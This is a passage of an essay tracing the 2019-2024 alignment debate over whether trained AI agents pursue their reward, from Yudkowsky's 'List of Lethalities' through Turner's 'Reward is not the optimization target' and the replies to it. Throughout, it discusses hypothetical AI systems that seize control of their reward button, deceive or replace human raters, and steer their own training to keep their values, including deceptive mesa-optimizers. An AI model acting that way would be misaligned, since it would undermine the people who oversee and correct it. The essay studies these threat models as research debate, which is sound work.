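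But in Yudkowsky's AI example, a general AI already exists and heavily optimizes a system inside itself. That system becomes an optimizer with its own goal, such as something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory, and takes over. Yudkowsky did not discuss reward or how the original AI had acquired its goals, so a reader could accept everything on the page and still expect a reinforcement learner to pursue its reward. He also thought that no system at the time optimized strongly enough to produce daemons.

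Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace this framework. They considered it "potentially misleading", partly because its terminology came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the optimizer sound too human. In their account, a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not something that emerges inside it. They also used evolution as an illustration, but warned that they did not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny".

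*Risks from Learned Optimization* presents other earlier research as having left out a step. It calls outer alignment the "traditional problem", which implies that inner alignment had received less attention. Research on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, had concentrated on finding a utility function that would make an agent corrigible if the agent maximized it. The paper points out that a system trained on that function might end up with a different objective. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the idea that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to rebel, but does not mention that the same book says a reinforcement learner's goal remains reward. It does not say that anyone had claimed a trained system's objective is the one it was trained on, and it does not describe the distinction between the two as common knowledge.

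### Mikulik, Ngo and Byrnes

Mikulik was blunter in his own essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, where he wrote that the distinction between an agent's reward and its goal is "crucial for clarity about AI alignment, yet is rarely drawn". He had just spent months working on the subject with other specialists, so his impression of what people in the field were saying deserves some weight. A reader who later nominated the essay for a prize called the distinction probably the most important point in the paper, and preferred Mikulik's explanation of it to the paper's.

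One of his arguments is too strong. He wrote that the reward function can't be the policy's objective because a policy can't pursue something it has no direct access to. But people plan for their grandchildren's lives after their own deaths, and a network could likewise infer that it has a reward and try to increase it. One commenter asked what would happen if designers showed an agent its reward during training, as if people saw a small light whenever they did something to increase their number of descendants. The commenter thought the agent would probably become more likely to tamper with its reward, because it could develop goals aimed at the reward itself.

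Another commenter objected to the title. Earlier writers, including Dewey in 2011, had used "reward maximizer" and "utility maximizer" for two kinds of agent, and the commenter argued that either kind could have a mesa-objective. The commenter classed rats, for example, as reward maximizers, even though their goals differ from evolution's. Mikulik thought the two distinctions were much the same but differed in emphasis. The commenter had the stronger argument, because knowing that an agent's goal came from training, and not from a programmer, doesn't tell us whether the goal is reward.

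Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, came closer to Turner's argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He wrote that an objective function is designers' most powerful tool because samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations, but that it does not define those motivations. He concluded that people should worry less about the most extreme ways to score well on an objective function, which would probably involve tampering, because they "won't ever come up during training". Ngo made this point about exploration, which the 2019 paper lacks, in a single sentence and did not work through the mechanism.

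In July 2021, Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, published *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He explained how model-based reinforcement learning relates to the more familiar idea of an agent with desires, and what follows for wireheading. He thought people might build general AI this way, largely because he thinks human intelligence comes from model-based learning within a single lifetime. In his account, evolution supplied the learning algorithm and the reward function, so the human counterpart of an AI's reward is a signal in the brain, not reproductive fitness. This makes the human evidence harder to interpret, because most people don't care about fitness as such, but many care about feeling good.

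His later essay *The technical alignment problem* defines such a system as inner aligned if its learned estimate of each plan's value agrees with the reward that the plan eventually brings. Since the planner ranks plans by these estimates, it pursues reward only as far as they are accurate. This extends the weak claim to planners, which Turner's 2023 note leaves out.

Byrnes also noticed an oddity that the 2019 paper had left unresolved. If an update leads an AI to think more highly of a plan to secretly hack its own reward system, the AI's estimate of the reward becomes more accurate. Its inner alignment has therefore improved, yet no designer would want the update. Byrnes accepted that such an update improves inner alignment but argued that designers should prevent it.

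### Why the point needed making

The three texts were all written by people who took the risk from AI seriously, and people seldom write essays to correct a mistake that nobody makes. The texts therefore suggest that between 2019 and 2021 a good part of their audience either believed that trained agents pursue reward or hadn't thought about it. Mikulik's complaint that people rarely drew the distinction fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. Ngo provides clearer evidence that some people made the mistake. He later wrote that the passage recorded a change in his own view, and he counted his past self among those who had made the mistake, though he thought there were fewer of them than Turner supposed.

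The same texts show that researchers worried about AI had already made the correction several times before 2022, on forums that others in the field read, so it did not come from outside the field that year. It was less well known among general readers. In April 2022, three months before Turner's essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explained the subject to a wide audience, using the 2019 paper as its main source, and introduced it as one of the "obscure and hard-to-understand areas of AI alignment".

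## Yudkowsky's 2022 "List of Lethalities"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) appeared on LessWrong in June, a month before Turner's essay. It gives several dozen reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone, and it became one of the forum's most popular posts. Both sides of the dispute with Turner cite it. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training an AI on an objective makes the AI pursue that objective. In item 19, he describes an AI that kills everyone to have "control of your reward button forever after".

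### Items 16 to 20

Item 16 is about loss functions, which are formulas that score a system's mistakes during training. Loss plays the same role as reward, except that lower is better. Yudkowsky writes that even very hard training on an exact loss function doesn't "thereby" create an AI that represents the function internally and keeps pursuing it in unfamiliar environments. He then goes beyond this weak claim, using the analogy with evolution that he had developed since 2001. Natural selection produced humans who don't pursue genetic fitness, and he sees "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again", because the first successful solutions that a real training process finds will not have the intended goal.

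In item 17, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to give a system a particular inner property or check that the system has it, because a loss function measures only outward behavior.

In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that an AI rewarded by human operators can get a high reward by doing what they want, but also by deceiving them or replacing them with something else that sends the reward signal. A high reward therefore doesn't prove that the AI behaved well. He concludes that "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", an AGI that strongly optimizes the signal "will kill you".

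Item 19 extends the point to everything an AI senses. Suppose an AI's score depends only on a webcam image, and its designers want the image to show healthy people. A photograph held in front of the lens can produce the same image, and so the same score, whatever formula the designers choose. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows a formula for which a high-scoring image always means that the people outside the webcam are safe.

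Item 20 is about the predictable errors of human raters. Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions, and on 5 of them they reliably prefer a popular mistake to the truth. An AI that always tells the truth wins approval on 95 questions, while one that has learned to predict the raters wins it on all 100. Yudkowsky writes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what the raters reward would kill them.

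### Turner's charge

Turner set out his objections item by item in early 2023. He summarized item 18 as the claim that people die even if they solve inner alignment, and he accepted that an AI which mainly valued its own reward would not value humans. But he objected that the item was beside the point, because nobody needs a reward signal that is safe to maximize. He thought the purpose of reward was to change how the AI thinks. He was harsher about item 19, which suggested to him that Yudkowsky did not deeply understand the thesis of *Reward is not the optimization target*.

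In December 2025 Turner made a broader charge. He wrote in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that prominent thinkers in 2022 "confidently forecast RL [reinforcement learning] doom on the basis of reward optimization". He thought they seemed to assume that reward optimization followed from the definition of RL, and his example was Yudkowsky's list. As far as he could recall, nobody else had objected to the argument. One reader doubted that anyone expects AIs to care about literal reward, for the same reason that nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. Item 16 of Yudkowsky's list makes the same argument. Another reader found it quite plausible that AIs would care about literal reward.

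In 2023, Turner read item 18 as a conditional statement and thought it irrelevant, but in 2025 he described the list as a forecast. The later charge is correct only if Yudkowsky wrote that trained systems will pursue reward, not just that such systems would be deadly.

### Testing the sentences

In item 18, Yudkowsky does not predict that an AI will want reward. He introduces that case with "even if", as a concession. Most of the item is about the reward signal and what can produce it, and those points hold whatever the AI wants. "Will kill you" is unhedged, but Yudkowsky applies it to "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal", and Turner says much the same about AIXI.

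Much of item 19 is conditional too. The line about the reward button describes a strategy that follows from certain goals "if optimized-over by a sufficiently powerful intelligence". Yudkowsky also calls the system's goal "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over", which suggests that he doesn't expect it to be reward.

Two sentences in item 19 fit Turner's reading better. Yudkowsky opens the item by writing that there is no known way to make anything in an AI point at particular things in its environment, "rather than relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". The contrast implies that people know how to point an AI at reward. He later writes that, "insofar as the current paradigm works at all", its "on-paper design properties" allow it to align an AI only with known, direct functions of sense data and reward.

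"Insofar as" could mean that training works to some extent and, to that extent, produces AIs that pursue reward or sensory input. That would be a claim about real systems, and Turner would be right about it. The phrase could also mean that even if training worked as designed, it could only aim an AI at reward or sensory input. "At all" and "on-paper" favor this second reading, since both suggest that practice falls short of theory. Yudkowsky had also just written in item 16 that practice does fall short, so he would have contradicted himself within a few paragraphs if item 19 were a forecast that training instills reward as a goal.

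Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one Bostrom made in 2014. Bostrom's "insofar as" implied that a reinforcement learner could have no final goal except reward. Yudkowsky's sentence covers only the goals that designers could instill on purpose, so it allows for any number of accidental ones.

Even as an upper limit, the sentence is doubtful. Turner answered that, despite the slogan that reinforcement learners maximize reward, these methods are designed so that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations can be about objects in the world. He added that nobody knows how to make an AI care about its reward, any more than how to make it care about people. Yudkowsky ought to agree, because he had written in item 17 that there is no general way to instill any particular inner property. Being able to calculate a score doesn't mean being able to make an AI want it,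 so a defender couldn't rescue the sentence by saying that designers can at least calculate reward and sensory functions during training, but not whether people are really well. Turner has therefore found a real error, or at least an unsupported contrast, in treating reward as the natural target of training.

Yudkowsky also doesn't clearly deny reward-seeking in item 16. He discusses loss functions "calculated using some simple concept", and often seems to mean that the AI won't learn the concept. An AI that was supposed to want doors but wanted the reward signal instead would be another example of that failure. In item 18, however, he treats the signal as something an AI could be inner-aligned on. If we apply item 16 to that case, he did not expect training to produce an AI that pursues the exact signal.

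### A dilemma for one kind of plan

Together, these items are an argument against a plan in which designers choose a signal, train hard on it, and rely on the AI to want what the signal measures. An AI that adopts the signal as its goal has a reason to seize control of the signal's source, and one that doesn't will end up with some goal that nobody chose. Reward-seeking is the best case for this plan because it is what happens when the training works. Yudkowsky treats it as possible, but not as the likely result.

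The difference matters less to his pessimism than one might expect. Let q be the probability that training makes reward the AI's goal, and p the probability that an accidental goal is fatal. If a powerful reward seeker is always fatal, as Yudkowsky believes, the overall probability of death is

q + (1 − q) · p

If p is 0.95, an invented figure, the total is 0.995 when q is 0.9 and about 0.95 when q is 0.01. Without reward-seeking the total is p, so the case depends on whether accidental goals are usually fatal.

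Items 16 to 20 don't establish that an AGI would try to kill everyone. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that he never specifically argued for this, and quoted the lines about optimizing reward as the nearest he came. Yudkowsky had written in his preamble that he assumed readers already knew why an AI with almost any goal would want resources and power. MIRI reprinted the list on its website, where a newer preamble explains this without involving reward, using the example of an AI that wants paperclips and kills people because it can use their atoms.

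Yudkowsky may not have planned items 16 and 18 as a dilemma. He called the original post "a poorly organized list of individual rants", and wrote that each item contradicts a false belief that somebody holds. Item 16 would then be for people who think an AI will want whatever they train it on, and item 18 for people who think human approval is a safe thing for it to want.

But Yudkowsky stated both halves together in a reply to *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, a forum post from the end of June 2022. The post collected arguments for and against his claim in item 21 that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment. He had argued that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at bad goals. One opposing argument in the post was that training on human preferences does hit back at bad goals. Yudkowsky replied that only the loss function hits back, and that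 it doesn't capture what people want, since "killing the humans and taking control of a reward button will max reward". He added that even a perfect loss function would not make alignment easy, because "outer optimization doesn't create good inner alignment".

The sentence about the button describes what would be optimal for reward, and the next sentence denies that training reliably produces a system optimizing for it. This is better evidence for the conditional reading than anything in the list. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 mesa-optimization paper, argued in a reply to Yudkowsky that he and three other researchers had already written about the list's core technical ideas, and traced items 16, 17 and 19 to the 2019 paper. He listed those items only by number, so his reply doesn't show whether he took item 19 as a forecast.

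Turner asked what it would mean for a loss function to capture what someone wants. Another participant in the June 2022 discussion gave the example of tic-tac-toe, with a reward of +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins and 0 otherwise. Turner replied with Hubinger's definition, under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it is aligned. A model that sets its own reward to +1 forever is optimal but doesn't play tic-tac-toe. By this definition nobody has solved alignment for tic-tac-toe, and Turner concluded that the definition sets the wrong standard. His example shows that the highest-scoring behavior is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky, who was worried about systems powerful enough to find and carry out that behavior.

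A participant in the same discussion wrote out the argument that Turner attributes to the list. Speaking for an imagined objector, the participant reasoned that if the training process works, it will produce "something that pursues positive feedback", because pursuing feedback scores highest. Turner replied "No", and added that people probably value something like positive feedback but are not generally reward optimizers. So the view he opposed was in circulation in 2022, but Yudkowsky argued against it in item 16, where he held that a real training process finds other high-scoring solutions first.

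In item 20, Yudkowsky comes closest to explaining why training might favor reward-seeking. The AI that predicts the raters in his example beats the truthful one by 5 points in 100, so training pushes towards the raters' approval and away from the truth. A commenter on the list thought AI assistance could make raters more reliable, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The reply was that a flawed check fails under a powerful enough search. If one proposal in a million fools the checker, a search through 100 million will turn up about 100 that do. This is a good argument against relying on the checker, but it assumes a system that searches for whatever passes the check. Exploiting the raters' mistakes is also specification gaming, and Turner said in 2025 that his essay had never been about that.

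In 2003 Yudkowsky called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal", assuming the AI would pursue whatever standard had reinforced it. In item 16 he rejects that assumption for trained systems, and he does not mention his earlier prediction in items 16 to 20. But Hibbard had proposed to hard-wire the standard, so the two passages may not be about the same kind of system.

### Turner's objection to the evolution argument

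Turner also disputed the evidence in item 16. Yudkowsky had called human evolution "the only case we know about" in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. Turner answered that every human childhood is another case. The brain's reward circuitry has shaped people's values billions of times. It does so through many small updates to a single learner, as neural network training does, whereas evolution selects among genomes. Turner granted that a brain is not a neural network, but argued that in nearly every way that childhood differs from AI training, evolution differs more.

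Yudkowsky had already predicted in item 15 that readers would "rationalize reasons" why the lesson doesn't apply to gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks, and would give too little weight to "our one data point". This doesn't answer Turner, because he was offering more data points.

Turner's evidence supports the conclusion of item 16 as it applies to reward. He believes that people grow up to want things other than the activation of their reward circuits, and in that sense he describes human values as inner alignment failures. The evidence is mixed, because many people do pursue pleasure. Still, Turner and Yudkowsky both use humans to argue that training on a signal tends to produce something that wants other things, though they disagree about whether this is bad.

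A commenter on Yudkowsky's list argued that the discovery that trained minds develop their own goals should make alignment look easier, because evolution could only reward a few crude things, yet people came to care about complicated things in the world. The reply was that humans did come to care about such things, but the process that led to this doesn't show how to make an AI care about a particular thing we choose. Another participant asked whether this meant that minds can care about reality but nobody knows how to aim them at a chosen part of it, and the answer was "Yes!" That is also the most natural reading of item 19, and it includes no prediction that the AI will want reward.

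Turner disagreed with item 21 for a related reason. He imagined an AI that comes to value bananas early in training. If it then grows more capable, it has a motive to steer its further training so that it keeps valuing bananas, since otherwise there would be fewer bananas. He therefore saw no general tendency for alignment to break down as abilities grow. He admitted that this was not an airtight argument for safety, because training might have given the AI the wrong values in the first place.

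## Turner's 2022 essay and the first replies

Turner thought that people who worried about reward-seeking had asked which policy would score highest without asking how training would reach it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022, he tried to follow training from one update to the next and concluded that it would probably not produce a reward optimizer. Commenters disputed almost every step of his argument, and several said that few people had made the mistake he was correcting.

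### What reward strengthens

Turner begins with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Those might include "The pizza shop is nearby" and a routine for taking out a wallet. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not more interested in reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. Turner considers this a possible path to wireheading.

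He originally concluded from this that agents "will not become reward optimizers" if they don't think about reward before they get it, because there is no such thinking to reinforce.

Paul Christiano objected that training also creates new ways of thinking. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, a language model that starts out as random numbers, ever comes to consider what words mean. Turner accepted that his wording had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like this, and he replaced it in November 2022. The revised essay says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It calls existing thoughts about reward "the most direct way" to become more of a reward optimizer, which allows for other ways. Turner kept his conclusion, but his argument, which had originally ruled out reward-seeking in such agents, now implied only that it was less likely.

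### Thoughts about trash and thoughts about reward

Turner next considers what a system is thinking when reward arrives. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash away. The thoughts that led to those button presses were about trash. Turner suggests calling the button's output a "cognition-updater" instead of "reward", because "reward" sounds pleasant. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would make it do so more often, and Turner asks why it would want that.

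An early robot might, however, think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner replied that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and nobody worries about that. This comparison is fair if the robot never leaves the room. But once training covers many rooms and tasks, reward follows all of the robot's successes, while only some of them happen near blue walls. Turner partly conceded this, writing that if an AI learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, whereas each skill is reinforced only by its own task.

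A small invented model shows how much this matters. With probability m the system reasons about how to get reward, which always succeeds. Otherwise it uses a skill that succeeds with probability h. Its chance of success is

J = m + (1 − m) · h

Raising m increases J at the rate 1 − h, and raising h increases it at the rate 1 − m. If m is 0.001 and h is 0.9, the rates are 0.1 and 0.999, so training pushes about ten times as hard on the skill (h) as on reasoning about reward (m). Turner made a similar point in the comments, that a system that already grabs and licks every lollipop it sees has little left to gain from a reward motive. But if there are ten tasks, each with its own skill, the pushes on reasoning about reward add up to 1, about as much as the push on any single skill.

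Turner wrote that he knew of no "tight mechanistic stories" in which an AI comes to care mainly about reward, and that he would love to hear some. Wei Dai offered one in which designers give a curious AI its reward as an input. The AI notices the number, sees that its own behavior affects it, and considers whether to try to raise it. Even if the AI decides not to, training will favor a slightly altered version that does try, because that version would get more reward.

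Quintin Pope answered that the learning algorithm can't reinforce a decision the AI never makes. Another commenter agreed but added that reinforcing one decision can make similar ones more likely, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Dai's last step therefore requires the AI either to make the decision by luck the first time or to generalize from a similar one. Turner admitted he had been "hyperbolic" in suggesting that people shouldn't even consider the hypothesis, and softened that passage.

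Richard Ngo thought that any sufficiently intelligent policy would have the concept of reward anyway, because it would understand machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, but said the question was whether training would turn the concept into something the AI values for its own sake. He gave up his blue-wall answer in 2025 because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

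### Selection for reward and for everything that comes with it

Turner argued that training can favor systems that score well without producing systems that care about the score. He noted that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it, a point Yudkowsky had made in his list a month earlier. Turner also described an agent that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so a reward optimizer has no advantage over an agent that just heads for the goal.

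This depends on reward and success coinciding exactly. Christiano thought they never would unless designers took "extraordinary pains". Wherever the reward is slightly wrong, a policy that chooses actions it expects to be rewarded will outscore one that tries to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like best. Steven Byrnes replied that training doesn't always select the highest-scoring policy, because other features of training, such as a preference for simpler networks, may favor one that earns a little less.

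Christiano's objection is strong for systems trained on human judgments, where there is always some gap to exploit. Turner's example of the red goal is a special case. Christiano was less impressed by the comparison with evolution, because he thought that human brains do much more than learn from reward and that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren. Turner answered that he had used evolution only to show that the inference "we select for X, so we get something that optimizes X" is invalid, which is enough for the weak claim but not for the strong one.

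### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner also thought that a capable system would deliberately avoid the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and that it would then put away less trash. This gives it a reason not to press, and a system with almost any other goal would have a similar reason. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. A LessWrong critic had made the same argument in 2013 about an AI with a robotic arm.

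In his reply to Christiano, Turner described an agent that has learned to like raspberries, which bring a reward of 1. A maze now contains a blueberry that would bring a reward of 100. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would make it like blueberries, so it stays out of the maze and its values never change.

How well this works depends on how reliably the agent can avoid the blueberry. If it eats only raspberries, its average reward is 1, and a REINFORCE update with that average as the baseline changes nothing. If it slips and eats the blueberry in one episode out of 100, the average rises to 1.99, which gives each blueberry an advantage of about 98 and each raspberry an advantage of −0.99. Training then discourages eating raspberries, which is the behavior the agent was trying to protect.

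One commenter noted that the 2019 mesa-optimization paper seemed to predict the reverse. In that paper, an agent that wants to keep its goal earns as much reward as it can during training, so that training won't change the goal. By that reasoning, the raspberry lover should eat the blueberry. Byrnes suggested that the two predictions are about different kinds of learning. He thought the paper was mostly about updates at the end of each episode, which act on the agent much as evolution does. His comments supporting Turner's point were about an agent that learns as it goes along, like a person who avoids an addictive drug.

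Another commenter thought that an agent clever enough to predict its own updates would also predict the extra reward and go for the blueberry, and offered to bet that a planning program called EfficientZero would do so. Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about reward circuitry in the brain. Who is right depends on whether the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, which would lead it to eat the blueberry, or by its present tastes, which would not.

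Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted a similar story in which an AI trained on human approval learns honesty first and then avoids any situation where trickery might be rewarded. He pointed out that training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things, which would push the AI towards such situations.

Even if Turner is right about this, the AI isn't necessarily safe. In a footnote, he quotes Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. Pope called this power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking, though people could lose control of the button in either case.

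### Convergence theorems

Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms always arrive at the policy with the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back to the situations that lead there. He imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug brings a single reward of 1,000, the journey takes 50 steps, and value shrinks by 5 percent with each step of delay. Seen from home, the trip is worth

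1,000 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 77

Staying at home for a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 20, so the algorithm will send the traveler abroad.

Turner argued that real learning doesn't force an agent to maximize reward, because the theorems that suggest otherwise assume far more exploration than a real agent can do. An AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself". He concluded that the theorems don't apply to real systems "even in spirit".

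One commenter replied that some people do travel for drugs, and some become addicts. Another pointed out that much of the work on reinforcement learning algorithms goes into making them explore enough, and that simulations can be reset. A fatal action in a simulation ends only one episode, so Turner's argument applies better to a robot in a house than to a program that practices on millions of tasks that can be restarted. In any case, the argument shows only that the theorems don't guarantee that training will produce a reward optimizer, and training could still produce one.

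### Whom Turner accused

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that "many people" seemed to expect very smart policies to be reward optimizers. His named examples were academics, and he didn't name Bostrom or Yudkowsky. He opened with Sutton and Barto's textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and said in a footnote that Sutton and Barto shared the mistake. An appendix quotes a survey of the field that describes the agent's job as maximizing "some long-run measure of reinforcement".

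Turner included himself among those who had thought reward was the optimization target, writing that even after his doctorate, "I still believed it." He acknowledged that he had met several alignment researchers who already understood the point, and he credited Mikulik and Byrnes with publishing parts of it. Byrnes had written in 2021 that experts sometimes talk "sloppily" as if agents planned to maximize reward, but Turner thought that in many cases the experts really believed it.

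Filan defended the quotations. He argued that maximizing reward is the agent's job in the sense that researchers would switch algorithms if theirs failed to do it. Turner had also quoted a paper on animal learning, which mentions maximizing the expected sum of future rewards as one goal that animals might have. Filan took "rewards" there to mean numbers representing how good things like food and mating are to the animal. On that reading, an animal that maximizes reward wants the food itself and would not accept a signal in its place. Turner thought the word referred to the signal.

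Ngo objected to talking about "the agent's" target. He preferred to separate the learning algorithm's target from that of the policy it produces, and he disliked Turner's title for implying that there was only one. He predicted that researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked in these terms. This distinction makes the textbook sentence easy to defend, because the sentence describes the purpose of learning without specifying what the trained policy pursues.

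Turner had cited *Reward is Enough*, a paper that Sutton co-wrote, as proof that the field didn't understand reward. He had searched for 15 minutes and found no reinforcement learning researcher objecting to it. Ngo answered that the paper's thesis, that maximizing reward is enough to drive intelligent behavior, could be true whatever goals the resulting policy had. He compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to say evolution optimizes for it. Turner reread the paper, decided he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the main points.

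Ngo was predicting how researchers would answer a carefully worded question, not describing what they had written. If he was right, they would have recognized the weak claim when they heard it. He didn't suggest that they expected trained systems to have goals other than reward.

### What the commenters said they already knew

Ngo gave the best-known version of the reply to Turner. He thought Turner had put the point "far too strongly" and that "fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect". The mistake was assuming that the reward function defines what the trained system wants, so Ngo was crediting other people with the weak claim. He did not accept the strong claim, arguing that if capable systems often seek reward as a means to other things, some will plausibly come to value it for itself.

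Christiano also agreed with Turner "at some level". He said that people working on alignment at AI labs were already discussing whether they could use the ways gradient descent falls short of the best policy. But he rejected the strong claim. For a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, he usually expected gradient descent to select policies that choose actions for their expected reward. His comment shows that some specialists were familiar with the weak claim, and that a leading alignment researcher in 2022 expected roughly what Turner was arguing against.

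Chris van Merwijk, second author of the 2019 paper, wrote that it already contained the essay's basic point. He said its argument about deceptive systems makes sense only if the reader understands that training reinforces what a system is already doing, but conceded that the paper might not have explained this well. He also recalled telling people, though not on LessWrong, that they shouldn't expect reinforcement learners to wirehead unless wireheading was an option during training. Of these replies, this comes closest to showing that someone knew the strong claim before the essay, but it is a memory of conversations and doesn't cover systems that could reach their reward during training.

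Turner told van Merwijk that he would change his mind about whether the point was new if he saw several earlier comments, by people he had not influenced, that clearly explained how reward builds up a system's thinking. Another commenter had found a passage of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about the risks of advanced AI. Drexler wrote that in systems trained on many tasks, rewards are "signals that guide training" and not something the agents value. The passage clearly makes the weak claim and anticipates Turner's view that a reward function is not a goal. But Drexler was describing practice at the time, and he allowed that reward-seeking learners could sometimes serve as models of dangerous agents. Turner later reread Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, was "pleasantly surprised", and gave earlier writers somewhat more credit.

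Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, replied that the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes a given reward function, which is the weak claim. He added that many alignment researchers "used to be making this mistake", although most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022. This admission is especially credible because he was defending the field. If he is right, most specialists had learned the weak claim before Turner's essay, but many of them had not always held it.

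Turner disagreed that everybody knew better, even in 2022. He said that one senior researcher, asked in private what a certain training setup would produce, had made the mistake and acknowledged it, and that another had made it after discussing the essay with him. He didn't name either of them. Another commenter, who also often had to explain the point, thought that people did understand it but hadn't applied it to the rest of their thinking about alignment. That would explain why Turner kept seeing the mistake while others felt that everybody knew better.

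Olli Järviniemi's later review of *Reward is not the optimization target* supports Turner on this. Järviniemi wrote that some people definitely make the mistakes the essay describes, and added, "I did." He had already come across the 2019 paper and could repeat terms such as "mesa-optimizer", but he didn't understand the idea until he read Turner some months later. His mistake was to believe, contrary to the weak claim, that reward is a system's target by definition or by design. He later retracted the review, partly to conform to people who disagreed with Turner. When he reinstated it, he added that he considered various forms of reward-seeking "very likely", so he had learned the weak claim from Turner without accepting the strong one.

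### The narrower essay

Byrnes told Turner in 2022 that the essay sounded broader and more confident than he would have been. He would have written about one class of algorithms and made only the weak claim, that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods and keeps the strong claim for those methods. Byrnes, however, had in mind model-based learning, including how people learn over a lifetime.

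The note weakens some of Turner's own evidence. He relied heavily on human examples, but people at least sometimes plan with a model of the world, so the narrower claim doesn't clearly cover them. One of these examples already fit his argument poorly. By his definition, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza for the reward, and he guessed in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He warned that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, and one choice about food doesn't make anyone a reward optimizer. Still, he accepted that some people care strongly about reward, and he expected intelligent AI to care about it a little.

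The argument about avoiding the button has a similar problem, because it works only if the agent predicts how an action will change its values. A model-free algorithm doesn't make such predictions. The policy it trains might learn to make them, but then it might also learn to predict reward and pursue it.

The writer Gwern made this objection in the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, using an example with two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns from REINFORCE to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior. But if the network has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the reward switches levers from time to time during training, it learns to detect a switch. It then changes levers after a few failures,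 even when training has ended and its parameters are fixed.

Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the network starts with a 1 percent probability that the levers have been swapped. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one. Three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, and a fourth raises them to 256:99, so the network should change levers after the fourth. A model-free algorithm has then produced a policy that uses reward to decide what to do next. Gwern concluded that Turner's claim fails even for the methods in his note.

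That is correct if the claim is that model-free training never produces a policy that pursues reward. Turner's claim was about what such training will probably produce, and the lever game was designed so that a policy had to track reward to do well. Getting reward is also the whole task in this game, so the game can't show whether the network would choose reward over doing a task.

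## The 2023 and 2024 exchanges: what people said they had believed

In replies to Turner in 2022, Van Merwijk recalled old conversations about wireheading, and Hubinger recalled that many alignment researchers had once made the mistake Turner described. Over the next two years, more people reported what they or their colleagues used to think. Memories of wording are unreliable, especially during a dispute, so a text from the time is better evidence. A recollection deserves more trust when it weakens the speaker's own side, as Hubinger's did.

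### Pope's objections and Yudkowsky's answer

In March 2023 Quintin Pope, who had developed shard theory with Turner, published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply to Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast. In the interview, Yudkowsky offered a "wild guess" that a language model trained very hard to predict humans might come to like "tiny, little pseudo-things" that meet its definition of a human and are much easier to predict than real people.

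Pope replied that optimizing a network on an objective "almost never" gives the network the goal of maximizing that objective. In his view, GPT models predict text without wanting to predict it well. He compared them to water, which loses gravitational energy by flowing downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to lose more. Human brains also learn to predict what the eyes will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the job easier. Pope added that models told they could influence their future training data don't simply pick the most predictable texts. After two readers objected, he conceded that he had overclaimed a bit about humans, who may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings if bad things tend to happen there.

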